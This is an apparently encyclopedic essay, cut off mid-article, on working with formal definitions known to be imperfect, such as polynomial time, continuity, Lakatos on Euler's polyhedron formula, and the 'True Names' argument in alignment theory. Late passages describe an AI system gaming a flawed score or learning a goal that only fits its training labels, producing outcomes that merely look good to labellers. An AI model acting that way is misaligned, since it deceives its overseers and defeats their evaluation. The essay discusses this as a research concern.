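# Provisional definitions known to be wrong, and what they do for theoretical research

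## What it means to work with a definition known to be wrong

To prove a theorem about randomness, security or intelligence, researchers must first replace the everyday word with a formal condition that a mathematical object either meets or fails. Often they use a condition that they know does not quite match the original idea. For example, computer scientists commonly count a problem as feasible if some algorithm solves it in at most a polynomial number of steps in the input size n, although they know that an algorithm needing n^100 steps is useless.

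A provisional definition is a formal definition that researchers use even though they know or suspect that it fails to capture the target notion, the informal idea they want to define. Mathematicians have long disputed whether it is wise to build on such definitions. The same dispute is now active in AI alignment theory, where several central terms have no accepted formal definition.

### Definitions that can be wrong and definitions that cannot

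A stipulative definition cannot be wrong, because it gives a word a meaning without claiming to match earlier usage. Anil Gupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that real raimexes are different. A descriptive definition is meant to match existing usage, so it can be wrong. If a philosopher's definition of "knowledge" excludes a clear case of knowledge, that case is a counterexample.

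The same formula can be used as a stipulation or as a claim. "Call a sequence K-random if it passes these tests" is a stipulation, while "a sequence is random if it passes these tests" is a claim. Any proof about the formula is the same in both cases, but the distinction matters for whether the resulting theorem has anything to do with randomness.

Most formal definitions in theoretical research sit somewhere between the two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of them in 1950. He used the term explication for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*). Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. It should also be exact and fruitful, which for a mathematical concept means that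 many theorems involve it. Finally, it should be simple, though simplicity counts only after the other three. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates why similarity is necessary with the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but hopeless as a definition.

Similarity is still a loose requirement. In Carnap's own example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* retells, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Ordinary speakers had counted them as fish, and biology gained by departing from that usage. Set theorists go further when they define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The definition has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair. Mathematicians accept this because the definition guarantees the one thing they need from pairs, that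 two pairs are equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal.

So a mismatch is a fault in a definition only when it affects a use that people wanted to keep. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication can "change the subject" by answering a question about the new concept instead of the original one. Carnap replied that many of the original questions were products of vague language and deserved to disappear. That reply seems to work better for philosophical puzzles than for practical concerns, because a person who wants to know whether an eavesdropper can read her messages still needs an answer after somebody redefines "secret".

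### How a definition fails

A definition may be too broad, covering cases that the target notion excludes, or too narrow, leaving out cases that belong. It may also rest on an idealisation, a deliberate false simplification. Polynomial time can be faulted in all three ways as a definition of "feasible". Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, examine the thesis that it is the right exact counterpart of that notion. The definition is too broad because, for every k, some polynomial-time problems need at least about n^k steps; with k = 100, an input of size ten takes about 10^100 steps. It is arguably also too narrow. Most people would call the nth Fibonacci number feasible to compute, since repeated addition on paper will do it. But one million has only 20 binary digits, while the millionth Fibonacci number has nearly 700,000. Each further digit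 of input roughly doubles the length of the answer, so just writing the answer down takes exponential time. Finally, the definition is an idealisation because it considers only how running time grows as inputs increase without limit, and ignores constant factors, although every real input has some fixed size.

Ladha and colleagues use empirical evidence to answer the objection that the definition is too broad. The problems proven to need enormous exponents were constructed only to be hard, while problems that people care about tend to have low exponents. In linear programming, the first polynomial algorithm took about n^4 steps, times a factor for the length of the numbers, and was too slow to use. By 2020, other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.38. Such examples cannot show how typical the pattern is, but they explain why researchers have been comfortable using a definition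 that everyone can see draws the line in the wrong place.

Inconsistency is a worse fault. Suppose a definition says that any English sentence is true exactly when things are as it states. Applied to "This sentence is not true", it yields a contradiction. Conditions can also make a definition trivial without contradicting each other. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that some plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirms". Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or only more probable than before, say from 1 per cent to 5. He admitted in the second edition of his 1950 book that he had confused the two himself in parts of the first.

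The hardest fault to notice in a definition is that it gets the known cases right for the wrong reason. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but someone else could have held the office first. A formal definition with this fault fits every existing example, so checking it against them doesn't reveal the problem. The fault shows up only when someone constructs a new example that the definition gets wrong.

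### A worked example: continuity

Informally, a continuous function changes without jumps, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. One tempting way to make this exact is to require that the function skip no values.

We provisionally call a function f on the real numbers continuous if, for any inputs a < b and any number c between f(a) and f(b), there is some t between a and b with f(t) = c.

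According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Darboux property*, some nineteenth-century mathematicians believed that this property is equivalent to continuity. A simple counterexample is the function with f(x) = sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0 and f(0) = 0. As x approaches 0, 1/x grows without limit in magnitude, so f swings between −1 and 1 ever faster.

The function meets the provisional definition. If a and b lie on the same side of 0, then f is continuous in the ordinary sense from a to b, so it takes every intermediate value. Otherwise the stretch from a to b includes 0, and either b > 0 or a < 0. The two cases are mirror images, so it is enough to prove the first. If b > 0, some whole number n is large enough that 1/(2πn) is less than b. As x runs from 1/(2π(n+1)) to 1/(2πn), 1/x runs through one full period of the sine, so f takes every value from −1 to 1. Both f(a) and f(b) lie in that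 range, so f takes every value c between them.

Yet f is not continuous at 0. Under the modern definition, continuity at 0 means that for every margin ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(0) whenever x is within δ of 0. No δ works for ε = 1/2, because f equals 1 at the points x = 1/(2πn + π/2), which come arbitrarily close to 0.

Accepting this odd-looking function as "continuous" would not save the provisional definition, because two functions that satisfy it can have a sum that does not. Let g(x) = −sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0 and g(0) = 1. The same argument shows that g skips no values. But f + g equals 0 everywhere except at 0, where it jumps to 1, so it never takes the value 1/2. In fact, every function is the sum of two functions that skip no values, so the definition fails on fruitfulness as well as on similarity.

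Some results proved under a provisional definition remain true after it is replaced. If continuity is provisionally defined as taking all intermediate values, a theorem about all continuous functions still holds under the modern definition, because every function that is continuous in the modern sense has that property. Theorems that conclude that a function is continuous are less safe. Gaston Darboux proved in 1875 that every derivative takes all intermediate values. Under the provisional definition, that result reads "every derivative is continuous", which is false in the modern sense. For example, the function x² sin(1/x), with value 0 at 0, has the derivative 2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x) away from 0, and the cosine term has no limit as x approaches 0. Darboux's proof remains valid, but its conclusion has to be stated without the word "continuous".

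Bernard Bolzano had called the intermediate-value definition "too wide" in the 1830s and outlined a function that satisfies it without being continuous. He blamed the definition partly on the textbook author Kästner, but Bair, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Continuity Between Cauchy and Bolzano*, argue from Kästner's text that this was probably unfair. Almost nobody learned of Bolzano's objection, because his manuscript, which Jarník (1981) discusses in *Bolzano's "Functionenlehre"*, was not published until 1930. People who did receive a counterexample were not always persuaded by it. Darboux sent x² sin(1/x) to Jules Houël, who was drafting a calculus textbook. Houël replied, in Barnett's paraphrase in *Monsters in the Mathematics Classroom*, that derivatives are continuous for all the functions he considers.

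### Known, suspected and later-found flaws

Analysts who equated continuity with skipping no values did not know their definition was wrong. They were in a different position from a computer scientist who equates efficient computation with polynomial time, knowing that this counts an impractical n^100 algorithm as efficient. Histories of flawed definitions tend to treat such cases as the same, but there are at least three situations to distinguish.

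Sometimes researchers know about the flaw from the start. Ladha and colleagues point out that Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who proposed polynomial time as a definition of "feasible" in 1965, never insisted that it was the exact meaning. Rogaway's *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019) describes a smaller case from cryptography, about methods of scrambling a computation so that someone can run it without learning its inputs. At first, the intuition was that this person should learn only the final output. But every real method also leaks at least the size of the computation, so none would count as private by that standard. Rogaway and his coauthors saw this and added to the definition an explicit statement of what a method may leak.

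In other cases researchers suspect a flaw but can't identify it. Alex Altair works in agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning. He writes that the field is "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones" (Altair 2025, *Agent foundations*). Some flaws are found only after people have relied on the definition. This happened with continuity and, much faster, with a 2012 definition of secure online encryption. Within two years, researchers had claimed that a dozen designs met that definition.

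Strictly, working with a definition known to be wrong means knowing about the flaw from the start. Cases where the flaw was only suspected, or was found later, are still indirect evidence about the practice. People who know where the gap is can keep their proofs away from it or mark the ones that depend on it. Houël could not, because he did not accept that there was a gap. The damage from a flaw found late therefore probably overstates the danger of knowingly using a flawed definition. Some danger remains, though, because a definition with one known flaw may have others that nobody has noticed, and later users may adopt the formula without learning of the warning.

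### Alignment theory and its vocabulary

Alignment theory is theoretical work on what it would take for AI systems to act as people intend. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual formula, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, does not settle whose values count or how closely a system must match them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, and describes one conception on which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out its users' tasks. Researchers in Altair's part of the field mostly try to state and prove theorems. He sees no use for experiments in his own work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand did not exist when he wrote and, in his view, existing models did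 not show the phenomenon. A critical commenter on his essay replies that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes anything, and that computation, his model of success, may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly.

The central words lack agreed definitions partly because they came from elsewhere and carry several meanings. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds no consensus on "agent" even in the early AI literature. Most authors required autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, while some added mobility, truthfulness, benevolence or rationality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component its experiments vary. "Goal" may mean the objective that programmers write down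 or whatever the trained system actually pursues. "Optimisation" may mean the training process that shapes a system or the system's own search for good outcomes. Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown by one's overseers, is easier to illustrate than to define, and Altair lists it among the concepts researchers still have to work out.

### Three views of the practice

One response is to take the best definition available, prove what one can, and use counterexamples and failed proofs to repair it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known defence of this approach. Others want to find the right concept before proving theorems. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls such a concept a True Name, meaning a mathematical formulation that still matches the idea even under a strong search for cases where it doesn't. A more sceptical camp distrusts formal definitions, or would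 postpone them until informal understanding or experiment has gone further.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Proving theorems before fixing the definition makes sense if using the definition exposes its flaws. Darboux pressed his counterexamples while reading Houël's draft proofs, which suggests that it can, but a definition that is right for the wrong reason could be used for years without anyone noticing. A wrong definition does little harm if most theorems fare as Darboux's did, keeping their proofs and changing a word, but if they collapse, years of work are lost. It also matters who finds the flaw. A colleague would report it, whereas an attacker, or an AI system searching for high scores on a faulty criterion, may exploit it long before anyone else notices. Planning to repair the definition later is sensible only where people can still do so, which becomes harder once textbooks,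 software and careers depend on the old one.

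## The case for proving first and repairing the definition later

Mathematicians often cannot tell which definition they need until they have tried to prove something with a poor one. Lakatos (1963) argued for this in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* through the history of one formula about polyhedra (roughly, solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids). He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and his students, with footnotes naming the mathematicians who held the students' opinions.

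### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the numbers of corners (vertices) V, edges E and faces F of a polyhedron:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square pyramid, the same formula gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler also tested prisms and other solids, and saw no reason to doubt that the formula held for all of them. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof, which Lakatos retells in three steps.

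1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat without tearing it. Edges may bend, but only the number of faces has changed, and it has dropped by one. So it is enough to prove that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so V − E + F stays the same. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
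3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face. Neither changes V − E + F. A single triangle remains at the end, and for that 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The third step is wrong as it stands. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edge or vertex, which changes the total. Removing only triangles on the boundary is not enough to fix this, because removing them in a bad order can still split the network in two and change the total. The proof also needs the claim that some suitable order exists. Cauchy thought this trivial, and according to Lakatos nobody proposed a proof of it until 1941.

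None of this casts doubt on the formula, because the cube still satisfies it. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a step of the proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conjecture itself a global counterexample. A purely local counterexample means that the proof needs improving, and there is reason to reconsider the definition of "polyhedron" only when somebody finds a global one.

### Solids that break the formula

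Simon Lhuilier published several global counterexamples in 1812–13. He got the idea for one from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw an opaque crystal inside a translucent one. The geometrical equivalent is a cube with a cubic cavity. The outer and inner surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

A picture frame also fails. If it is made of four straight bars that meet at diagonal joints, each bar has four long faces and four long edges, and each joint adds four vertices and four short edges, so 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Johannes Kepler had described a stranger case in 1619, the small stellated dodecahedron, whose faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. If only the tips of the stars count as vertices, then 12 − 30 + 12 = −6.

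| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Where Cauchy's proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Flattening: the surface is in two separate pieces |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Flattening: the surface has a tunnel |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | Flattening: the star faces do not form a sphere-like surface |
| Small cube standing on the middle of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Drawing diagonals: one face is a ring |

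All of these solids meet Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 definition, a solid bounded by plane faces, at least if a star counts as a face. So either the theorem or the definition had to change.

### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is surrender, which means dropping the conjecture and its proof. This is logically sound, because one counterexample refutes a general claim, but it does not explain why V − E + F = 2 for cubes, prisms and pyramids.

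Monster-barring saves the theorem by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. The geometer Ernest de Jonquières argued in 1890 that the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, because a point cannot travel over its whole surface. That suggests defining a polyhedron as a connected surface, but two tetrahedra that share an edge also meet this definition, and they give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. August Möbius excluded them by requiring that exactly two polygons meet at every edge. De Jonquières excluded the picture frame by requiring that every point lie on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Lakatos points out that this also excludes some ordinary solids with dents. Richard Baltzer went furthest, suggesting that the name be reserved for solids that obey the formula, which would make the theorem true by definition and not worth proving.

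Exception-barring means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the theorem to exclude them. Lhuilier listed the exceptions he knew, and the editor of the journal thought the list complete. Twenty years later Johann Hessel found the joined tetrahedra, which were not on it. A more cautious version restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This version is true but too narrow. A cube with one face replaced by a shallow pyramid pointing inwards is not convex, yet it still gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Convexity has little to do with why the formula holds.

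Monster-adjustment means recounting a counterexample's faces, edges and vertices so that it fits the formula. If each point of a star face is treated as a separate triangle, the small stellated dodecahedron has 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are legitimate, but the only reason to prefer this one is that it saves the formula. Louis Poinsot used the star polyhedra as a counterexample in 1809, but by 1858 he was declaring that the formula held for every polyhedron, including the stars, without mentioning that he had changed his mind.

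Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the lemma (an intermediate claim in the proof) that the counterexample violates and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame cannot be stretched flat after losing a face, so he calls polyhedra that can be "simple" and restricts the formula to them. This condition also rules out the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the stars.

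The small cube on top of a larger one then refutes the improved theorem, because it is simple but has V − E + F = 3. The fault is in the second step of the proof. The top of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one, and a line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge doesn't cut it in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. One student proposes to allow only triangular faces, which would exclude even the ordinary cube. The teacher answers that the proof only needs each diagonal to split its face in two. Faces with this property are called simply connected, and the theorem becomes that a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces satisfies V − E + F = 2.

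Like monster-barring, this method excludes cases by adding conditions, but it takes those conditions from the proof. A student in the dialogue notes that the lemma "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would exclude a troublesome cylinder just as well as a serious condition would. It would also exclude the cube, and mathematicians would learn nothing about either shape. When a condition comes from the proof, they can see what goes wrong in the excluded case, and so where to look for others like it.

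### Why a proof can improve a definition

A proof-generated definition comes from asking what a proof needs. It can include new cases as well as exclude old ones. Cauchy's argument, for example, doesn't require flat faces or straight edges. A political map on a globe can be treated as a polyhedron, with countries as faces, borders as edges and the points where three countries meet as vertices. The proof works as well for this map as for a cube, as long as no country is ring-shaped, as Italy is around San Marino. Someone defining "polyhedron" by generalising from cubes, prisms and pyramids would have no reason to include the map.

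Cauchy missed this because he imagined the surface as rigid. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could bend, and Arthur Cayley noticed in 1861 that the edges could too. The better definition was implicit in the proof for decades before anyone extracted it.

Other proofs of the formula produce other definitions. Joseph Gergonne's proof applies to solids whose whole inside could be seen through one face. Legendre's applies to solids whose faces can be projected onto a surrounding sphere from some point inside without overlapping. Both cover all convex solids and some dented ones, but Cauchy's also covers solids too badly dented for either. Mathematicians would have struggled to choose among these definitions before anyone had the proofs.

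The best evidence for the method is that it eventually explains some of the exceptions. Take two polyhedra that each satisfy Euler's formula, so that their totals add up to 4, and glue a face of one to a matching face of the other. Both glued faces vanish. The vertices and edges around them merge in pairs, but a polygon has as many vertices as edges, so those losses cancel. The new total is 4 − 2 = 2, as before. Now glue the solids together in two places, as when two U-shaped blocks form a frame. Four faces vanish and the total is 0, exactly the value for the picture frame. If the surface of a solid is in one piece and never touches or crosses itself, the general formula is

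V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r

where t is the number of tunnels and r is the number of extra edges needed to cut ring-shaped faces open. The condition leaves out the two tetrahedra that share an edge, and the small stellated dodecahedron, whose faces pass through one another. The small cube on the larger one has t = 0 and r = 1, which gives 3. If the front and back of a picture frame are each a single ring, then t = 1 and r = 2, and the total is 2 again. Counting confirms it: 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. This solid satisfies Euler's original formula even though it violates both conditions of the repaired theorem, because the two deviations cancel.

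Even the definition of "tunnel" needed repair. In 1812–13 Lhuilier had guessed a similar formula that depended on the number of tunnels in a solid, but that number is unclear when the tunnels branch. Later mathematicians settled it by counting how many closed cuts can be made while leaving the surface in one piece. Lakatos argues that they arrived at this concept by trying to prove and refute Lhuilier's guess, not by analysing what people meant by "tunnel".

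### Concept-stretching

The picture frame may not have refuted Euler's formula. People who discussed polyhedra in 1750 were thinking of crystal-like solids without tunnels, and the formula was true for those. Late in the dialogue, a student called Pi argues that the monster-barrers had kept the old concept while their critics widened it. Legendre's definition covered the frame only because he had worded it too loosely.

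Lakatos calls this widening concept-stretching, and he thinks mathematicians are often right to accept it. They can refuse it and keep a true theorem about a small family of solids, or they can let the word cover more, accept that the old theorem is now false, and look for a better one. The second choice produced the general formula above.

Unlike in Carnap's explication, the notion being defined changes as researchers work, and this changes what it means for a definition to be wrong. Pi, a character in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, says that the original concept of polyhedron has disappeared by the end, and that the theorem is about whatever objects the proof applies to. Lakatos therefore opposed making the clarification of concepts a "preliminary to any scientific discussion".

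That freedom has a drawback that the example does not show. Nobody had a practical need to know about polyhedra as they were defined in 1750, so nobody lost anything when the subject changed. With a word like "secret", people do have such a need, and they would lose something if the subject changed.

### Cauchy and the sum of continuous functions

The second main example comes from analysis, the theory behind calculus. Cauchy's textbook of 1821 contains a theorem that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample:

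sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Every term is continuous. For φ between −π and π the sum is φ/2, so it approaches π/2 as φ rises towards π. But at π every term is 0, so the sum is also 0.

Cauchy's argument splits the sum s(x) into its first n terms, s_n(x), and the remainder, r_n(x). When x changes by a small amount h, the change in the sum is at most

|s_n(x + h) − s_n(x)| + |r_n(x + h)| + |r_n(x)|.

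Since the series converges at x, a large enough n makes r_n(x) small. With that n fixed, s_n is a finite sum of continuous functions, so it changes little when h is small. But r_n(x + h) may not be small, because although the series also converges at x + h, it may need far more terms there to come equally close to its sum. Abel's series needs more terms the closer φ is to π, and no fixed number is enough for all values of φ.

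According to Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Abel responded by restricting the theorem to a safe domain, functions that can be written as power series. That avoided the exceptions but left out many functions for which the theorem holds. In 1847, Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and looked for the missing assumption, which in its modern form is uniform convergence: for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that |r_n(x)| < ε for every n ≥ N and every x in the interval. The same n can then be used for every x, so each of the three parts above can be made smaller than ε, and the proof works.

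It is hard to see how anyone would have found this condition by collecting examples of well-behaved series. It also turned out to be useful elsewhere. If a series of continuous functions converges uniformly on a finite interval, one can integrate the sum term by term. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes a longer statement of Lakatos's method that includes this kind of check, where mathematicians look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems. A concept that also appears in those proofs is probably more than a repair to one theorem.

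Uniform convergence guarantees that a sum of continuous functions is continuous, but a sum can be continuous without it. For example, a series whose nth partial sum is nx/(1 + n²x²) converges to 0 at every x, so its sum is continuous. But the nth partial sum equals ½ at x = 1/n, so the convergence is not uniform. Asking what a proof needs gives a condition that is sufficient for that proof, but a different proof may need less.

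### The general thesis and its relatives

The general thesis is that researchers in a young field should try to prove and refute conjectures before their definitions are settled, because a failed proof shows which part of a definition matters. Lakatos limits this to growing theories. The teacher in his dialogue warns that proving a theorem in a mature theory may not change it.

The idea combines several older ones. George Pólya gave Lakatos his interest in how mathematicians find results, and Karl Popper gave him the view that knowledge is fallible and grows through criticism. *Lakatos between the hegelian devil and the popperian deep blue sea* (Motterlini, 2002) places him between Popper and Hegel. Hegel thought that ideas develop through history by way of their own conflicts. Popper's influence explains why Lakatos looks for refutations, and Hegel's explains why he expects a refuted concept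 to turn into a richer one.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt made a similar case for science in 1987, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*. His main example was early genetics. When a parent's chromosomes exchange segments, genes that lay on the same chromosome can become separated. A simple model assumes that exchanges at different places are independent. If an exchange occurs between genes A and B in 10 per cent of offspring, and between B and C in 10 per cent, the model predicts that both occur together in 1 per cent. Breeders usually found fewer double exchanges over short distances, because one exchange makes another nearby less likely. They needed the false model's prediction as a baseline to measure this effect.

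Wimsatt thought a false model is useful when researchers can trace its failures to particular assumptions, and much less useful when it is wrong throughout or merely fits the data. Cauchy's proof meets this condition because mathematicians could trace each counterexample to a step in it. Some alignment theorists reason in a similar way when they begin with agents that have unlimited computing power, an approach known as unbounded analysis.

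### Objections

Lakatos described his dialogue as a "rationally reconstructed" version of history, and *Conceptual Change in Mathematics and Science* (2023) compares it to a play within a play, with the footnotes as a commentary on the drama. The footnotes sometimes contradict the dialogue. The character Pi says that early geometers had only simple polyhedra in mind, but Lakatos admits in a footnote that this is false, because Kepler had already studied star polyhedra. Lakatos adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions".

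Currie replies that the dialogue is ordered to teach the method, and that Lakatos should have relied more on the merits of his rules and less on their agreement with history. This is fair as a defence of the rules, since Cauchy's proof does fail at the places the dialogue identifies, whoever noticed first. But the history is poor evidence that researchers will use the method promptly. Jacob Steiner read Lhuilier's list of exceptions and still concluded in 1826 that the formula holds for all polyhedra. Nobody pointed out the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof in print until J. C. Becker did in 1869, nearly sixty years after the proof.

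Historians also dispute what Cauchy meant in 1821. He reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and in 1853 he restated his theorem for series that "always" converge. He tested the series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose sum jumps at 0, by setting x = 1/n. The terms after the nth then add up to about 0.62 however large n becomes, so the series fails his condition. Some historians think he had intended this stronger condition all along, and Lakatos came to defend such a reading in a later essay. Others think Cauchy made a mistake and corrected it. If the first group is right, Abel's series refuted the theorem only after later readers had changed the meaning of "converges", and the example is closer to concept-stretching than to repairing an error.

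Seidel's priority is also doubtful. Karl Weierstrass had used uniform convergence in an 1841 manuscript, so analysing a refuted proof was not the only way to reach it. This does not affect the logic of the repair, but it makes the claim that refutation was necessary look weak.

A broader objection is that most mathematics does not develop this way. Nobody had to revise the definition of "prime number" to keep Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (2023), the logician Solomon Feferman criticises Lakatos's account at length and defends logic as a way to analyse the structure of mathematics. Corfield asks how mathematics advanced before the 1840s, when Lakatos thought the method was discovered, and how concepts change once a theory has axioms. He doubts that any simple set of techniques could describe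 what mathematicians do.

The restriction to young theories answers part of this. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, treats the variation of concepts through their axioms as the main force in the evolution of mathematics, which would extend Lakatos's idea to mature theories. Still, it seems safest to drop the general claim about growth. The case for working with provisional definitions depends only on the weaker claim that a proof sometimes reveals how to improve a definition when inspecting examples would not. The cases of polyhedra and uniform convergence support this weaker claim.

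Concept-stretching needs limits. A sceptical student in the dialogue argues that any statement becomes false if its terms are stretched far enough. His example is that two and two make five if "adding" means packing two two-pound articles in a box that weighs one pound. Another student suggests holding some terms fixed, especially logical words such as "all" and "not". Currie points out that this does not help with "polyhedron", which is not a logical word. Someone could stretch it to cover continuous functions and then ask how many edges they have. He doubts that any general rule separates fruitful stretching from the merely annoying kind.

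Lakatos's partial test is that a counterexample deserves attention if an extended version of the proof can explain it, as the gluing argument explains the picture frame. The plain cylinder is harder to judge. It has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, and an argument that builds solids up from vertices cannot explain it. The cylinder may be a pointless case or a sign that the theory needs a new start. The test can justify stretching a concept afterwards, but it is little help in deciding whether to stretch it.

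### What the method takes for granted

Polyhedra were an unusually easy subject for this method. Anyone who suspects that a solid breaks Euler's formula can count its vertices, edges and faces in a few minutes, and others can check the count. Researchers correct bad definitions much less often when a counterexample takes years to construct, or when they can't agree whether it is one.

The method also depends on people who want to find counterexamples and colleagues who will accept them. A student in Lakatos's dialogue says that if nobody can refute a doubtful lemma, people stop suspecting it and the proof becomes respectable. So a lack of counterexamples may mean that the definition is good, or only that people have stopped looking for them.

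Above all, mistakes about polyhedra harmed nobody. De Jonquières was still defending Euler's formula against its exceptions in 1890, almost eighty years after Lhuilier published them, and the delay only made geometry somewhat less clear. In encryption, however, a faulty definition can expose people's messages before anyone repairs it.

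## The case for finding the right concept before building on it

People who use a definition have good reason to find the right one first if somebody will exploit a faulty one before they can repair it. John Wentworth made this argument for AI alignment in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which he wrote for newcomers who wondered why some alignment researchers study questions such as what it means to optimise something.

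### What a strong search does to a proxy

A proxy is something people measure or aim at in place of what they care about. In a story Wentworth tells, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of nails too small to use. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory produced nails like lumps of steel. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later extended the law beyond economics, saying that any measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

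A provisional definition is a proxy for the target notion. A rare mismatch between the two does little harm while people only use the definition to describe cases they happen to meet. But once somebody searches for cases that satisfy the definition, the mismatches may be the easiest to find, just as a factory judged by how many nails it makes can most easily raise the count by making tiny ones. Polynomial time, as a definition of efficiency, has largely escaped this problem because nobody gains by designing an algorithm that takes n^100 steps and calling it efficient.

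Wentworth applies the law to a deliberately simple alignment plan in which people label an AI system's actions as good or bad, and developers train the system to produce good ones. But people sometimes approve of bad things that look good. The system may also learn a goal that matches the labels only in training, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans invented condoms. In both cases the system seems to behave well at first. Wentworth expects serious trouble when a powerful system searches hard for high scores. It might create a world that looks wonderful to the labellers but isn't actually good.

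He therefore wants True Names, which would hold up under that kind of search. A True Name for human values would solve the problem of faulty labels, and a formal "pointer" from which an AI system could work out those values might solve it too. True Names for "goal" and "optimiser" would let researchers inspect a trained system for goals they did not intend.

### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

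Wentworth's main evidence that True Names exist comes from information theory. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals might design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An attacker may still extract secrets using more complicated statistics. If the radio signal instead had zero mutual information with the internal signals, no analysis of it could reveal anything about them.

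A small example shows the difference. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². Two varying quantities have zero correlation exactly when their covariance is zero. Writing E for the average, the covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

So the device passes the correlation test, even though Y reveals a lot about the secret X. If Y = 0, X must be 0, and if Y = 1, X is either −1 or 1. Seeing Y raises an attacker's chance of guessing X correctly from one in three to two in three.

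Mutual information measures how much Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three equally likely values have an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. After the attacker sees Y, no uncertainty remains if Y = 0, and one bit remains if Y = 1, which happens two times in three. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit, and

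I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) ≈ 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits.

Correlation can miss a relationship between X and Y because it detects only straight-line trends. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, meaning that seeing Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X. No calculation on Y can then improve a guess about X, however much computing power an attacker has.

Engineers still have to apply the definition to the right signals. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a device's radio signal and its electricity use may each carry no information about a key, but reveal it together. For example, the key could be one random bit, the radio could leak an unrelated random bit, and the electricity use could show whether the two bits are equal. An attacker with both leaks could then work out the key. Engineers can prevent this by requiring zero mutual information between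 the key and everything the attacker can observe, but the definition does not specify what the attacker can observe. Attackers have broken encryption protocols with valid security proofs by using observations that the proofs left out.

### Why a small error can be harmless

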